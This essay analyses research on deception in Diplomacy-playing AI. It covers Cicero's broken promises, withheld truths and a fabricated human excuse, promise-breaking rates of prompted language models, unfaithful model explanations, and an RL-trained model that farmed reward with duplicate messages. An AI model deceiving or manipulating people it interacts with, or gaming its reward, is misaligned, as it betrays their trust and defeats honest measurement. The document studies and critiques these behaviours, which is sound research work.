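A player can negotiate well with or without telling the truth. Wongkamjan and colleagues argue that a program that has mastered Diplomacy would keep its messages consistent with its actions, but could also use communication to deceive. Honesty is hard to measure because the record of a game contains only messages and orders, so a broken promise looks the same whether the player lied, changed its mind or wrote the wrong order.

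### One betrayal and five kinds of failure

Suppose Austria has an army in Serbia, Italy has one in Greece, and Turkey has one in Bulgaria. Austria promises to support the Italian attack on Bulgaria, and means it. Turkey then offers to support an Austrian attack on Greece. Austria accepts, rewrites its orders and attacks at a strength of 2 against 1, so the Italian army has to retreat. (Italy's own attack on Bulgaria does not cut the Turkish support, because it comes from the region that Austria is attacking.)

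| Failure | How it would occur in this case | Evidence needed to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Austria promises support, or confirms the promise, when it already plans to attack Greece | Austria's plan when it sent the message |
| Broken promise | Austria's final orders do not include the support | The message and the orders |
| Change of plan | Austria means its promise, then accepts Turkey's offer | Austria's plans before and after the offer |
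| Withheld truth | Austria does not tell Italy about the new plan | The new plan and Austria's later messages |
| Order error | Austria still intends to help, but the game engine rejects its support order | Austria's plan and the order it submitted |

In the case described, Austria changes its plan, withholds the truth and breaks its promise, but it doesn't lie. If Italy asks before the deadline whether the deal still stands and Austria says yes, Austria also lies. If Austria warns Italy in time, it still breaks its promise, but Italy can keep its army in Greece and support it from a neighboring region.

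Although Austria was sincere when it made the promise, the promise also gives Austria more to gain from betraying Italy. Italy believed Austria and ordered its army to move, and a unit ordered to move cannot receive support to hold.

One way to identify lies is to ask players about each message as they send it. *It Takes Two to Lie* presents Diplomacy conversations in which senders marked whether they meant each message to be truthful and recipients marked whether they believed it. The senders' labels don't depend on later orders, so they distinguish a lie from a change of plan. The intent behind each of Cicero's messages could serve the same purpose.

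### The dispute over Cicero

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" by controlling its messages through the planner. Mike Lewis went further, describing Cicero as designed never to backstab intentionally. A single deliberate backstab would show that this design had failed, but a few wouldn't refute "largely honest", which is a claim about frequency.

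Peter Park and colleagues searched Cicero's game records and public sources for such cases. Their paper, *AI Deception*, appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *Patterns* in 2024. It argues that honest commitment requires a player to mean a promise when making it and then to keep it, and that Cicero failed on both counts.

Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to form an alliance against England and invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would support an English move from the North Sea to Belgium. Once England believed this, Cicero reported back to Germany. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the message as "England thinks I'm supporting him." At the end of the turn, Cicero attacked England in Belgium. (The preprint describes the promise differently, as an offer to defend England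 if anyone invaded the North Sea.)

Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero planned the attack with Germany before it promised England anything. For a human player, that would be strong evidence of a lie. But Cicero chooses its orders again whenever it sends or receives a message, so it could have planned to support England when it made the promise, even if its plans before and after were hostile. The essay rejects this interpretation as an absurd way to think about deception. Another explanation is that the plan was hostile throughout, and the dialogue model wrote a message that contradicted it and got past the filters.

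Cicero certainly broke its promise to England. It also withheld the truth, since it told Germany about England's mistaken belief but did not correct England. It may well have lied too, but the messages and orders don't prove this because they don't show what Cicero intended when it wrote to England.

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarized zone, an area that both would keep their units out of, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. This looks like an undisclosed change of plan. In another game, Cicero played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement by attacking Russia. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take its gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. That may be true, because the planner does predict other players' attacks. But the dialogue model never receives the planner's reasons, so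 it may have written an excuse that people often give.

Cicero told its clearest falsehood after a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied, "I am on the phone with my gf." Park and colleagues suggest that this answer may have increased the player's trust. The fabrication helped Cicero pass as human, but it did not concern Cicero's plans, so it is not evidence about how Cicero treats its promises.

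As far as the available reports show, Meta has not responded publicly to the individual cases. According to an Agence France-Presse story in the Taipei Times (2024), the company did not contest the claim that Cicero had deceived people. It replied that Cicero was purely a research project, with models trained only to play Diplomacy, and that Meta had no plans to use the work in its products.

The developers gave their fuller defense before the criticism, in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*. In it, Andrew Goff of the Cicero team says that Cicero played better when it didn't lie. He says it did not volunteer its plans but usually answered honestly when asked. It did well even when it told its targets about an attack, he adds, because a player who admits to attacking is more credible when promising peace. The article concludes that Cicero does not lie, a stronger claim than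 Goff's "usually."

Park and colleagues looked for examples of deception and took two of them from a single game, so their evidence can't show how often Cicero deceived people. The preprint of *AI Deception* calls Cicero "an expert liar," which seems exaggerated. Jonathan May, who studied Cicero's games against people, says in Lee's article that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous." His team's detector flagged broken promises less often in Cicero's messages than in people's.

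The two sides also use different standards. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system literally has beliefs and goals. A program could meet that definition by repeatedly making sincere promises, each consistent with its plan at the time, and then abandoning them.

*We need to talk about Cicero* argues that Meta's standard is too weak, because a plan that can change every few seconds hardly counts as an intention. It considers Park and colleagues' standard too strict, because people may have good reasons to back out of a commitment. For example, someone who agrees to share an apartment and then gets a dream job in another town may reasonably withdraw, especially if they tell the other person right away. By this more moderate standard, Austria may accept Turkey's offer but should warn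 Italy. Cicero would still fall short, because nothing in its design requires it to do so.

### When a message matches the plan

Writing messages to match a plan would make an agent honest if four conditions held, but Cicero meets none of them: the plan stays fixed, the messages always express it, silence misleads nobody, and the planner gains nothing from other players' false beliefs.

Cicero can change its plan for a small gain. Suppose people who promise support give it 80% of the time and attack their partner 1% of the time. Cicero uses λ = 0.003 when choosing its own orders, so it will attack once doing so raises its expected score by more than 0.003 × log(0.80/0.01), or about 1.3 percentage points. At λ = 0.1, which is within the range it uses to predict other players, the attack would have to raise its expected score by about 44 points.

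Cicero's messages usually express its plan, but the contradiction filter missed about a third of the contradictions in Meta's small test sample. At the rates in that sample, a little under 1% of the messages Cicero sent would have contradicted its plan, or about one per game.

*We need to talk about Cicero* cites a commenter who argues that when Cicero offers to keep Galicia demilitarized, it may only be writing what successful players tend to write in that position. Training the dialogue model on intents partly answers this objection, because it teaches the model to connect its wording with particular orders. But the intents cover only the current turn and the next movement turn, so a promise of a lasting alliance isn't tied to specific orders.

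Silence can also mislead. In the Austrian example, Italy will assume the deal still stands unless it hears otherwise. Cicero can send nothing, and the supplement to the Cicero paper notes that ignoring a message can be an advantage, such as when another player suggests an undesirable plan. The excuse Zijlstra recalled, about a missed message, shows that Cicero could avoid lying about its orders and still lie about why it had not replied.

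Finally, another player's false beliefs can help the planner. Once Austria plans to attack Greece, a message that keeps Italy moving toward Bulgaria will score better than a warning, so the value filter, when used, is likely to remove the warning.

Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the contradiction filter favors messages that lead the other player to expect Cicero's real orders, while the value filter favors messages that influence the other player to Cicero's benefit. The two filters are compatible when Cicero plans to cooperate but conflict when it plans to attack. If Goff is right that openness about attacks does little harm, the value filter probably overestimates the benefit of secrecy, because it doesn't account for Cicero's reputation.

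### How often prompted models break promises

Duffy and colleagues measured how often four prompted models kept their word, using eight games per model. Each model played France.

The researchers used two instances of GPT-4o as judges. The first read France's messages, picked out promises and sorted them into four types. If it found several possible promises, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. The second judge compared the promise with France's next orders to decide whether France had kept it. Violations included attacking a player after promising not to, supporting someone else's attack on that player, and failing to give promised support.

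| Model | Defense promises broken | Neutrality promises broken | Joint-attack promises broken | Support promises broken | All promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

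The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are calculated from the mix of promises each model made. Defense promises include non-aggression pacts and offers of protection. Neutrality promises are commitments to stay out of a conflict.

All four models broke most of their promises to attack together or give support, and kept most of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models may understand what a promise would make them give up strategically, keeping those that are easy to keep and breaking those that would limit them most.

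But a player can keep a neutrality promise by holding, as these models often did. To keep a promise of support, France has to work out the right support order, which the scaffold did not list. So the same pattern could appear even if the models had no sense of strategic disadvantage.

The kinds of promises a model makes also affect its overall rate. Almost half of Kimi-K2's promises were about joint attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. If Kimi-K2 had made Gemini's mix of promises, its rate would have been about 48%, so the mix explains only a small part of the gap.

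Most of the gap comes from defense and neutrality promises, which Kimi-K2 broke almost three times as often as Gemini. Breaking such a promise usually requires attacking someone or helping an attacker, so order errors are a less likely explanation. This is better evidence than the overall rates that the models made different choices, although eight games per model is a small sample.

### Why these figures are not lying rates

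The judges were not very consistent. Duffy and colleagues gave 50 messages to GPT-4o at three settings that vary how random its answers are. The judgments agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These numbers imply a chance agreement of 68%, because (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Chance agreement is probably this high because one answer was much more common than the other. For example, two judges who each gave that answer at random 80% of the time would agree on 68% of messages.

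If the judges' disagreements came from independent mistakes, each judge would be wrong about 9% of the time. A model that broke 20% of its promises would then appear to break about 25%, because the judge would mistake more kept promises for broken ones than broken promises for kept ones. The true error rate could be higher, since all three judges were the same model and may have made the same mistakes, which measuring their agreement would not reveal.

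The definition of a promise was also broad. The first judge's instructions covered conditional promises and implicit agreements that begin with phrases such as "Let's" or "We should." If France proposes a joint attack on Munich, one of Germany's home centers, and Italy refuses, France has little reason to go ahead. The judge could still record a broken promise, which may be one reason the rates for joint attacks are so high. The judge might also check a player's orders against a promise from the first round of negotiation, even if the player openly agreed on a new plan in the third.

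Order errors also break promises. If the engine rejects a promised support order, Italy gets no help even though France meant to give it. At a 10% error rate, which is within the benchmark's range, a promise that depends on two orders would fail 19% of the time. That is not enough to explain why models broke at least two thirds of their support promises, although the error rate for support orders was probably higher.

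Even perfect judges could not have measured lying with this method, because they saw only the promises and the orders. The second judge also had to classify each betrayal as strategic, opportunistic, chaotic or made under pressure, but it had no access to the model's private notes, so it could not tell whether France had planned the betrayal when it made the promise.

The rates cannot be compared with those from Cicero's games against people either. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 0.76% for Cicero as a share of all its messages to people, most of which made no promise, while Duffy and colleagues report a share of promises. The two studies also used different detectors and opponents, so the figures are not evidence that prompted models are dozens of times less honest than Cicero.

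### Punishing betrayal and spotting it early

An agent may also keep its word because it would be worse off if it didn't. In experiments by Kramár and colleagues, this was true of simple contract-breakers when most of the other players punished them.

Cicero rarely punished anyone, but prompted players can record betrayals in their notes or relationship ratings and punish them later. Such players have to identify betrayals correctly. The programs in the contract experiments could do this easily because their agreements named exact orders. In ordinary conversation, a player might punish an ally for an order error or for not following a proposal that nobody accepted. Punishment also deters less near the end of a game with a fixed final year, when a betrayed player has no time left to respond.

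Players can also try to recognize deceptive offers before accepting them. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from Cicero to find proposals where deception is likely. Such a model estimates how much each player would gain from an action, so it can help show when a player has a reason to deceive. According to the paper, the main difficulty is measuring what the deceiver gains and what the victim loses.

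The Austrian example shows why such estimates are useful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Austria can expect a final score of 0.20 if it supports the Italian attack on Bulgaria, and 0.26 if it takes Greece while Italy attacks. Italy can expect 0.21 if Austria keeps its word and 0.12 if it does not. If Italy accepts the offer, Austria gains 0.06 by betraying it and Italy loses 0.09, however friendly Austria's message sounds. Italy could ask Austria to prove its good faith first or keep a unit back to defend Greece.

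An honest Austria, however, would have the same incentives to deceive, so a detector that relied on them alone would flag many sincere offers. Cicero's value estimates also leave out the damage betrayal would do to Austria's reputation, which would make betrayal look more attractive than it is. A detector would do better if it also considered whether Austria had kept similar promises before.

### What private notes can reveal

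Prompted players leave some evidence of their intentions in the summary that Duffy and colleagues' scaffold has them write after negotiation. If France writes there that it will not give Italy the promised support, and then withholds it, France broke the promise deliberately rather than through an order error.

This still doesn't prove that France lied, because it wrote the note after the promise and may have changed its plan in between. The evidence would be stronger if France wrote the note first and then repeated the promise. A scaffold could collect such evidence by prompting the model for its planned orders before every message. This would require more model calls, and the repeated prompting might change how the model plays. The existing prompt already reminds the model that it could break its agreements.

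The diary from Kimi-K2's game as France has the same limitation. In the fall of 1906, France demanded that Italy withdraw its armies, and offered in return to move an army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps. Duffy and colleagues call the invasion of 1908 a betrayal, and it did break the peace that France had offered. But the 1908 diary entry does not show whether France already planned to invade when it made the offer, although an army in Tuscany, next to Rome, was unlikely to reassure Italy.

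A model's notes may also be inaccurate. The preprint of *AI Deception* describes experiments in which language models gave false explanations for their answers. In one, a model justified its choice of a crime suspect at length, but tests showed that it had based the choice on race. A Diplomacy model could likewise write that it fears an Italian attack when its decision came from something else in the prompt, such as an instruction to expand aggressively.

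Cicero's intents are a more reliable record than a prompted model's notes, because the same planner produces Cicero's intents and its orders, while a prompted model's orders can contradict its notes. Researchers could measure how much the notes influence the orders by replaying a turn many times with an edited note. For example, they could change France's stated intention from betraying Italy to supporting it, leave everything else the same, and count how often France's orders change. If the orders rarely changed, the notes would be poor evidence of what the model will do.

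## Training general language models on Diplomacy

Training a general language model's parameters on Diplomacy is a middle course between prompting the model and building an agent like Cicero. This changes the model itself, whereas Richelieu stored experience from its practice and left its model unchanged. DipLLM learned no-press play this way from a planner's calculations. Good Start Labs, a company that makes game environments for training AI, trained a much larger model by having it play full-press games and rewarding it for its results.

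### Choosing one unit's order at a time

Cicero's planner collects a few dozen sets of orders and compares them. A language model that writes its orders directly has no such list, and there are too many possible sets for it to compare them all. *DipLLM* estimates that each unit has about 26 possible orders, so two units have 676 combinations and ten have about 140 trillion.

DipLLM, which uses Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, chooses orders one unit at a time, with a separate prompt for each. The prompt contains a description of the board, the previous turn's orders, the orders the model has already chosen this turn, and candidate orders for the next unit. In the paper's example, three Turkish units already have their orders, and the model has to complete a sentence about the best order for the fleet in the Ionian Sea. A player with ten units makes ten small choices, and each can take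 the earlier ones into account. For example, a support order can name a move the model has just chosen.

Write s for the position, D for the number of units and a₁ to a_D for their orders. The probability of a whole set of orders is then

π(a₁, …, a_D | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) · π₂(a₂ | s, a₁) · … · π_D(a_D | s, a₁, …, a_{D−1})

Any policy can be split up like this, so the method does not rule out any coordinated plan. Finding the right probabilities for the first unit is difficult, though, because the value of its order depends on what the other units will do.

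### The target policy

DipLLM's training starts from a target for complete sets of orders:

π*(a) ∝ exp(Q(a) + β · log τ(a))

Q(a) is the expected score of the set a, τ is the anchor policy, and β sets the influence of human habit. The formula is close to piKL's, with β in place of λ, but it does not divide the expected score by β.

The target for a single unit adds up the weights of all the complete sets that are still possible after its order:

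Q_d(a_d) = log Σ exp(Q(a) + β · log τ(a))

The sum covers every set that contains the orders already chosen, the order a_d for the current unit, and any orders for the remaining units. The unit's target policy then gives each order a probability proportional to its share of the weight:

π_d(a_d) = exp(Q_d(a_d)) / Σ exp(Q_d(b))

Here b runs over all the orders open to that unit.

Suppose Italy has an army in Greece and a fleet in the Aegean Sea, and a Turkish army holds Bulgaria without support. The Italian army can attack Bulgaria or hold, and the fleet can support that attack or hold. The numbers below are invented, with β = 1 and values larger than real scores to make the effect visible.

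| Italian orders | Anchor probability τ | Value Q | Weight τ × exp(Q) | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army attacks, fleet supports | 0.4 | 2 | 2.96 | 83% |
| Army attacks, fleet holds | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 3% |
| Army holds, fleet supports | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 3% |
| Both hold | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 11% |

The army's order comes first. The two sets in which it attacks have a total weight of 3.06, so the value of attacking is log 3.06, or about 1.12. The two sets in which it holds have a total weight of 0.50, so the value of holding is about −0.69. The army should therefore attack with probability 3.06/3.56, or 86%. If it does, the fleet should support it with probability 2.96/3.06, or 97%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 83% for a supported attack, the same as in the table.

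The fleet's choice depends on the army's, and this dependence matters more than the order of the choices. If each unit chose independently with the same overall probabilities, the army would still attack 86% of the time and the fleet would still support 86% of the time, but their orders would fail to match on 24% of turns, compared with 6% under the target policy.

*DipLLM* proves that the unit-by-unit targets multiply to give the target for the whole set, and that piKL's guarantee for two-player games also holds for this method. The guarantee doesn't cover seven-player games, and a trained network only approximates its target.

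### Turning the target into training examples

Adding up the weights of trillions of sets is impossible, so the researchers searched for good complete sets of orders and used the weight of each set as an estimate for every order in it. The estimate is a lower bound because the true sum can't be smaller than one of its terms. In the Italian example, the estimate for the army's attack would be log 2.96, or 1.08, while the exact value is 1.12. The estimate would be less accurate in a position with many equally good ways to continue.

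Training then maximizes the average of

exp(Q_d) · log π_φ(a_d | s, a₁, …, a_{d−1})

where π_φ is the language model's policy. Without the first factor, this would be ordinary fine-tuning. The factor makes some examples count more. If each of the four Italian sets appeared once in the data, both orders in the first set would count about 30 times as much as both orders in the second. The researchers used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small number of additional ones.

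### A specialized teacher

The examples came from games played by DipNet, the 2019 imitation policy. A piKL search then improved on DipNet's choices, comparing up to 50 candidate sets of orders over 256 rounds. The search used DipNet as its anchor policy, to stay close to human play, and scored the orders with a value function already trained by reinforcement learning. The examples therefore relied on specialized Diplomacy systems for both the positions and the choice of orders.

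This changes the meaning of the paper's best-known claim, that DipLLM surpassed Cicero with 1.5% of the data Cicero required. The Cicero paper gives no exact number, so the researchers estimated Cicero's data from its use of graphics processors, and the 1.5% is not a ratio of games. The figure also doesn't seem to include the data used to train the teachers, such as the human games behind DipNet. DipLLM shows that a general model can learn efficiently from existing specialized tools, but not that it could have reached the same level without them. The paper lists this dependence on outside data as a limitation.

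After training, DipLLM needs no search during a game and takes 10% to 20% of Cicero's time per turn. Its parameters now contain some of the knowledge that the planner had to compute by simulation.

### Which Cicero did DipLLM beat?

All the games were no-press, so DipLLM's results don't measure negotiation. In the main comparison, each agent played one country against six copies of another agent from the same pool, and no agent used search. Cicero therefore played without dialogue or its planner, and its policy network chose orders directly.

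| Agent | Score | Solo victories | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% | 27.4% |
| Cicero, without search | 20.8% | 20.5% | 29.4% |
| DNVI, a version of DORA that started from human games | 6.6% | 4.3% | 59.9% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% | 62.3% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% | 68.8% |

DipLLM's lead of 2.2 points over Cicero is hard to assess because the paper describes the number of games only as "numerous" and reports standard errors that seem inconsistent with each other. A solo-victory rate of 22.3% ± 0.2% implies about 43,000 independent games, while DipLLM's survival rate of 50.3% ± 0.7% implies about 5,000, although both should come from the same games.

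The researchers also tested DipLLM against six copies of Cicero that used search. DipLLM won more than an equal share of its games, one seventh (14.3%), however many rounds of search Cicero used. This is the stronger result because Cicero was designed to plan, but the margin may have been small. In a further test, DipLLM scored 16.7% without search and 20.2% with ten rounds of its own. The paper names Cicero as the opponent in one place and DipNet in another. Cicero seems more likely, since DipLLM scored 29.4% against DipNet elsewhere.

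The pool did not include the most important opponent, Diplodocus, the no-press specialist that Bakhtin and colleagues entered in a tournament with people. It also had no human players. In another pool, with general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025, DipLLM scored 60.7%, compared with 16.3% for o3-mini, 14.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% for GPT-4o. Those models are now several generations old.

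### How much did the training add?

The researchers removed the unit-by-unit format and the fine-tuning one at a time to separate their effects, and tested each resulting version against six copies of DipNet.

| Unit-by-unit orders | Fine-tuning | Score | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 0.8% | 80.8% |
| Yes | No | 9.9% | 53.3% |
| Yes | Yes | 29.4% | 29.0% |

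Fine-tuning barely helped when the model gave all its orders at once, but it tripled the score when the model was prompted separately for each unit. The third row is relevant to prompted players in general, because it shows that an 8-billion-parameter model got most of the way to an equal share against a specialized network without fine-tuning. Separate prompts perhaps helped because each required an easier decision. Choosing orders one after another can't explain the improvement, because a language model writes one word at a time, so even the version that gave all its orders at once settled on each order before starting the next.

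The list of candidate orders may also explain part of the model's performance. In the paper's example, it contains only six orders for the Ionian fleet and omits legal ones, such as a hold or a move to Albania. If the program that made the list dropped mostly bad orders, it made the model's choice easier.

A comparison with DipNet suggests that general pretraining made learning faster. DipNet was ahead when both models had trained on few games, since it could already play Diplomacy. DipLLM had overtaken DipNet after 100 games and led by 6.7 points after 500. But DipNet was trained with an older method than DipLLM, so the lead reflects the training method as well as the model.

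### Why conversation makes training harder

DipLLM avoided most of the problems of full-press training because its planner scored each turn's orders separately, but messages have no such score. The benefit of a friendly message in 1902 may appear only when a neighbor decides not to attack in 1905, and by then the model has written dozens more. If the only reward is the final result, the training algorithm has to divide credit for it among several hundred messages and orders.

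*DipLLM* reports that even for silent play, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, gave poor results because it was often unclear which set of orders was better.

Simulating conversation also takes a lot of computation. Cicero's team left it out of self-play for this reason, and a language model needs many requests to play even part of a full-press game. If a model learns only from results, its messages may also drift away from how people write, because any message that gets opponents to respond in a way that improves the result is rewarded.

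Some negotiation tasks are easier to train on because success is simple to check. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a single negotiating agent directly and contrasts this approach with systems that attach a language model to external strategic logic. Training a Diplomacy agent the same way requires a reward that arrives before the game ends.

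### Reinforcement learning on full-press games

In December 2025, Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was trained to play France in full-press games. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies how its behavior changed. Six copies of Grok-4-fast, whose parameters stayed fixed, played the other countries, according to Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL*, the description published with the trained model.

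The model uses software tools to look up the board and the legal orders, send messages, write and read a diary, submit orders and end the phase. Each game stops after ten phases. A game year has at least three phases, so training covers little more than the first three years and never reaches an endgame.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares games with one another. The model plays 16 games from identical conditions, and each game receives an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average:

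A(i) = R(i) − (1/16) · Σ R(j)

If the average reward is 5 and one game earns 7, training makes everything the model wrote in that game more likely, including any foolish messages. A game that earns 3 has the opposite effect. Over many games, useful choices should become more likely because they appear more often in games with higher rewards.

To avoid waiting for a final result, the designers paid the model throughout the game:

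- 1 point for each center gained, and minus 1 for each center lost
- 0.2 points in every phase for each center above the three that France starts with
- 0.02 points for each message in a movement phase, and minus 0.05 for each message in a retreat or winter phase
- minus 0.1 for each badly formed request to a tool

The run used 128 games for each parameter update. It stopped after 95 hours and 3,184 games, with 25 of the 240 planned updates complete. At that pace, all 240 would have taken about 38 days. Yan and colleagues put the training cost at about $30,000.

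| Updates completed | Average reward | Average centers | Model steps per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 3.93 | 117 |
| 6 | 4.39 | 4.29 | 140 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 4.68 | 170 |
| 18 | 6.42 | 4.81 | 181 |
| 24 | 7.01 | 4.87 | 221 |

The reward more than tripled, but France gained less than one extra center on average and ended with about a seventh of the board. Some of the remaining increase in reward may have come from sending more messages. A hundred extra messages in movement phases earn 2 points, as much as a center that France captures halfway through the game and keeps. Good Start Labs cautions that these are training rewards and that the run had no separate evaluation, so the results don't show how well the model would play against other opponents or as other countries.

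### What the model learned from its reward

Yan and colleagues searched the game records with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They used these features as labels for the text, such as "royal titles", and looked for labels that became more or less common during training.

They found that the model had begun to send duplicate messages, which is unsurprising when each message earns a reward. More surprisingly, it also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. The behavior had apparently spread from one action to a similar one.

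The model also increasingly wrote as Napoleon, with imperial titles, and sometimes switched languages. The training included no penalty for departing from the original model's behavior, and nothing like the anchor policy in Cicero's self-play. The Napoleon persona may do no harm against Grok-4-fast, but nobody has tested how people would react to it.

Other changes look more useful. The model asked more questions to gather information and corrected its own reasoning more often. The researchers also considered whether it had learned to propose pacts while secretly planning to attack the same countries. Telling an AI judge about this supposed trend did not significantly help it tell apart excerpts from early and late in training, so the study is not good evidence that training made the model more deceptive.

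In a second training run, the reward leveled off while the first run's kept rising. The researchers traced the difference to the tool that ends a phase, which only the first run's model learned to use correctly. The runs began to differ in their use of the tool at the sixth update, three updates before their rewards separated. Part of what reinforcement learning teaches a Diplomacy player may therefore be how to operate the software scaffold.

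### Putting the lessons back into a prompt

Some of the learned habits may also work as instructions. Yan and colleagues took ten patterns from the training records, including building coalitions and exchanging favors, and added them to the prompt of an untrained Qwen3 model that played France. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65.

The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests. That value is consistent with 20 games per prompt, but the paper describes ten. With ten, the same averages and spreads give a p-value slightly above 0.05. The experiment also didn't compare the instructions with ordinary advice. Duffy and colleagues had already improved Devstral-Small's results with a more aggressive prompt written by people, so instructions taken from a $30,000 training run may be no better than those an experienced player could write for free.

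### Does Diplomacy training help with other tasks?

Training a language model on Diplomacy could be worthwhile even for people with no interest in the game if it also improved the model at other tasks. Duffy (2026), in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, reports that the trained Qwen3 model improved by more than 10% on other games, such as the card game Hanabi and the word game Wordle. It also did better on Tau2, a test of customer support conversations, and on AssetOpsBench, which covers industrial operations such as equipment maintenance. According to Duffy, the AI company Arcee uses the same Diplomacy environment to train its Trinity models.

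Duffy is the chief executive of Good Start Labs, which uses games to generate training data for AI developers, according to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games*. The company therefore benefits if skills learned in games transfer to other tasks. Duffy's explanation is that Diplomacy teaches a model to keep track of context and shifting priorities, which customer support also requires. But the model also practiced using tools over long sessions, and that practice alone could improve its Tau2 results. Training a copy of the model on an equally long task with the same kinds of tools, but no rivals, would help separate these explanations.

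Studies of simpler games make some transfer plausible. In *SPIRAL* (2025), models that practiced two-player games against improving copies of themselves gained up to 10% across eight reasoning benchmarks, more than models that imitated 25,000 expert games. *Playpen* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization improved results on the dialogue games used in training, but only GRPO also helped with unfamiliar ones. If that pattern holds, Good Start Labs' method is more likely to produce general gains than DipLLM's weighted imitation.

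However, skills learned in one game do not automatically transfer to other tasks. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that ordinary self-play tends to teach tricks specific to one game, and proposes reinforcing only the games in which a model's reasoning would also apply elsewhere. Training can also carry over in unwanted ways. In siddharthmb's *2026.RA.Fairness-GRPO*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model practiced six-party negotiations against copies of itself, with a reward meant to make it fairer. It then behaved more selfishly than the untrained model in standard bargaining games.

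## Whether general models have made agents like Cicero obsolete

An agent like Cicero can be obsolete in one sense but not another. It is obsolete as a player if general-purpose models now play better, as an investment if they cost less to build or run, and altogether if nobody has a use for it any more.

Diplomacy programs have gone out of date before. Wongkamjan and colleagues list earlier agents, including Albert, SillyNegoBot and DipBlue, that negotiated in DAIDE, a formal syntax for proposing alliances and moves, rather than in ordinary English as Cicero does. In 2019, DipNet proved far stronger at no-press play than the best handcrafted program. Its developers could show this because the two programs could play each other.

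The case that Cicero has now met the same fate runs roughly as follows:

- General models can play complete full-press games without training on Diplomacy.
- Newer models play better than older ones.
- The current models therefore play better than Cicero.
- They also cost less, because a prompted player needs no human game records and no networks of its own.
- Cicero has no purpose except to play well, so a stronger and cheaper player replaces it.

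Duffy and colleagues established the opening claim in 2025. Only a year earlier, a study they cite had found that no model matched people across several strategy games and that GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random play.

Claims that a model plays well without training on Diplomacy are getting harder to verify. According to Every, Good Start Labs, which supplies training data to AI developers, began with Diplomacy, so a 2026 model that plays well may have been trained on the game. In that case, general models would still have overtaken Cicero, but partly because of specialized training.

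### Rankings since 2025

Good Start Labs' Diplomacy Arena covers 15 models. The *Diplomacy Arena* page on CodeSOTA, a site that compares AI benchmarks, lists each model's best public result on a scale from 0 to 100%. Duffy and colleagues' benchmark also included five of these models.

| Model | Diplomacy Arena | 2025 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | |
| o3 | 58% | 41.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58% | |
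| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% | 39.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | |
| GPT-5, minimal setting | 54% | |
| GLM-4.6 | 53% | |
| Kimi-K2 | 53% | 40.6 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 49% | |
| o4-mini | 45% | 39.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41% | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 33% | |
| AFM-4.5B | 31% | |

The five shared models appear in almost the same order on both lists, with only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi-K2 swapped. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but Good Start Labs grew out of the same project as the 2025 benchmark, so the two tests may share much of their software.

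CodeSOTA does not explain what a model has to do to earn 100%. The scores can't be shares of a fixed total from games these models played only against each other, because a total split among seven players averages 14.3% each, and even the last model on the list has 31%. Either the other seats held weaker players or the score measures something else.

The list only weakly supports the claim that newer models play better. Gemini 3 Pro came out about seven months after o3 and leads it by two points, but the list gives no margin of error. GPT-5 ranks below o3, but it apparently played at its lowest reasoning setting, and Every found that its play depends heavily on the prompt. None of the 15 models dates from 2026.

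A chart posted on X in September 2026 includes newer models. It shows GPT-6 Astra far ahead in skill, with little lying, and Claude models highest in lying and betrayal. The post appears to be the only public record of the test, and it doesn't explain who the opponents were, how play was scored or what counted as a lie. The chart is a reason to expect the best 2026 models to play well, but it can't show that they play better than Cicero.

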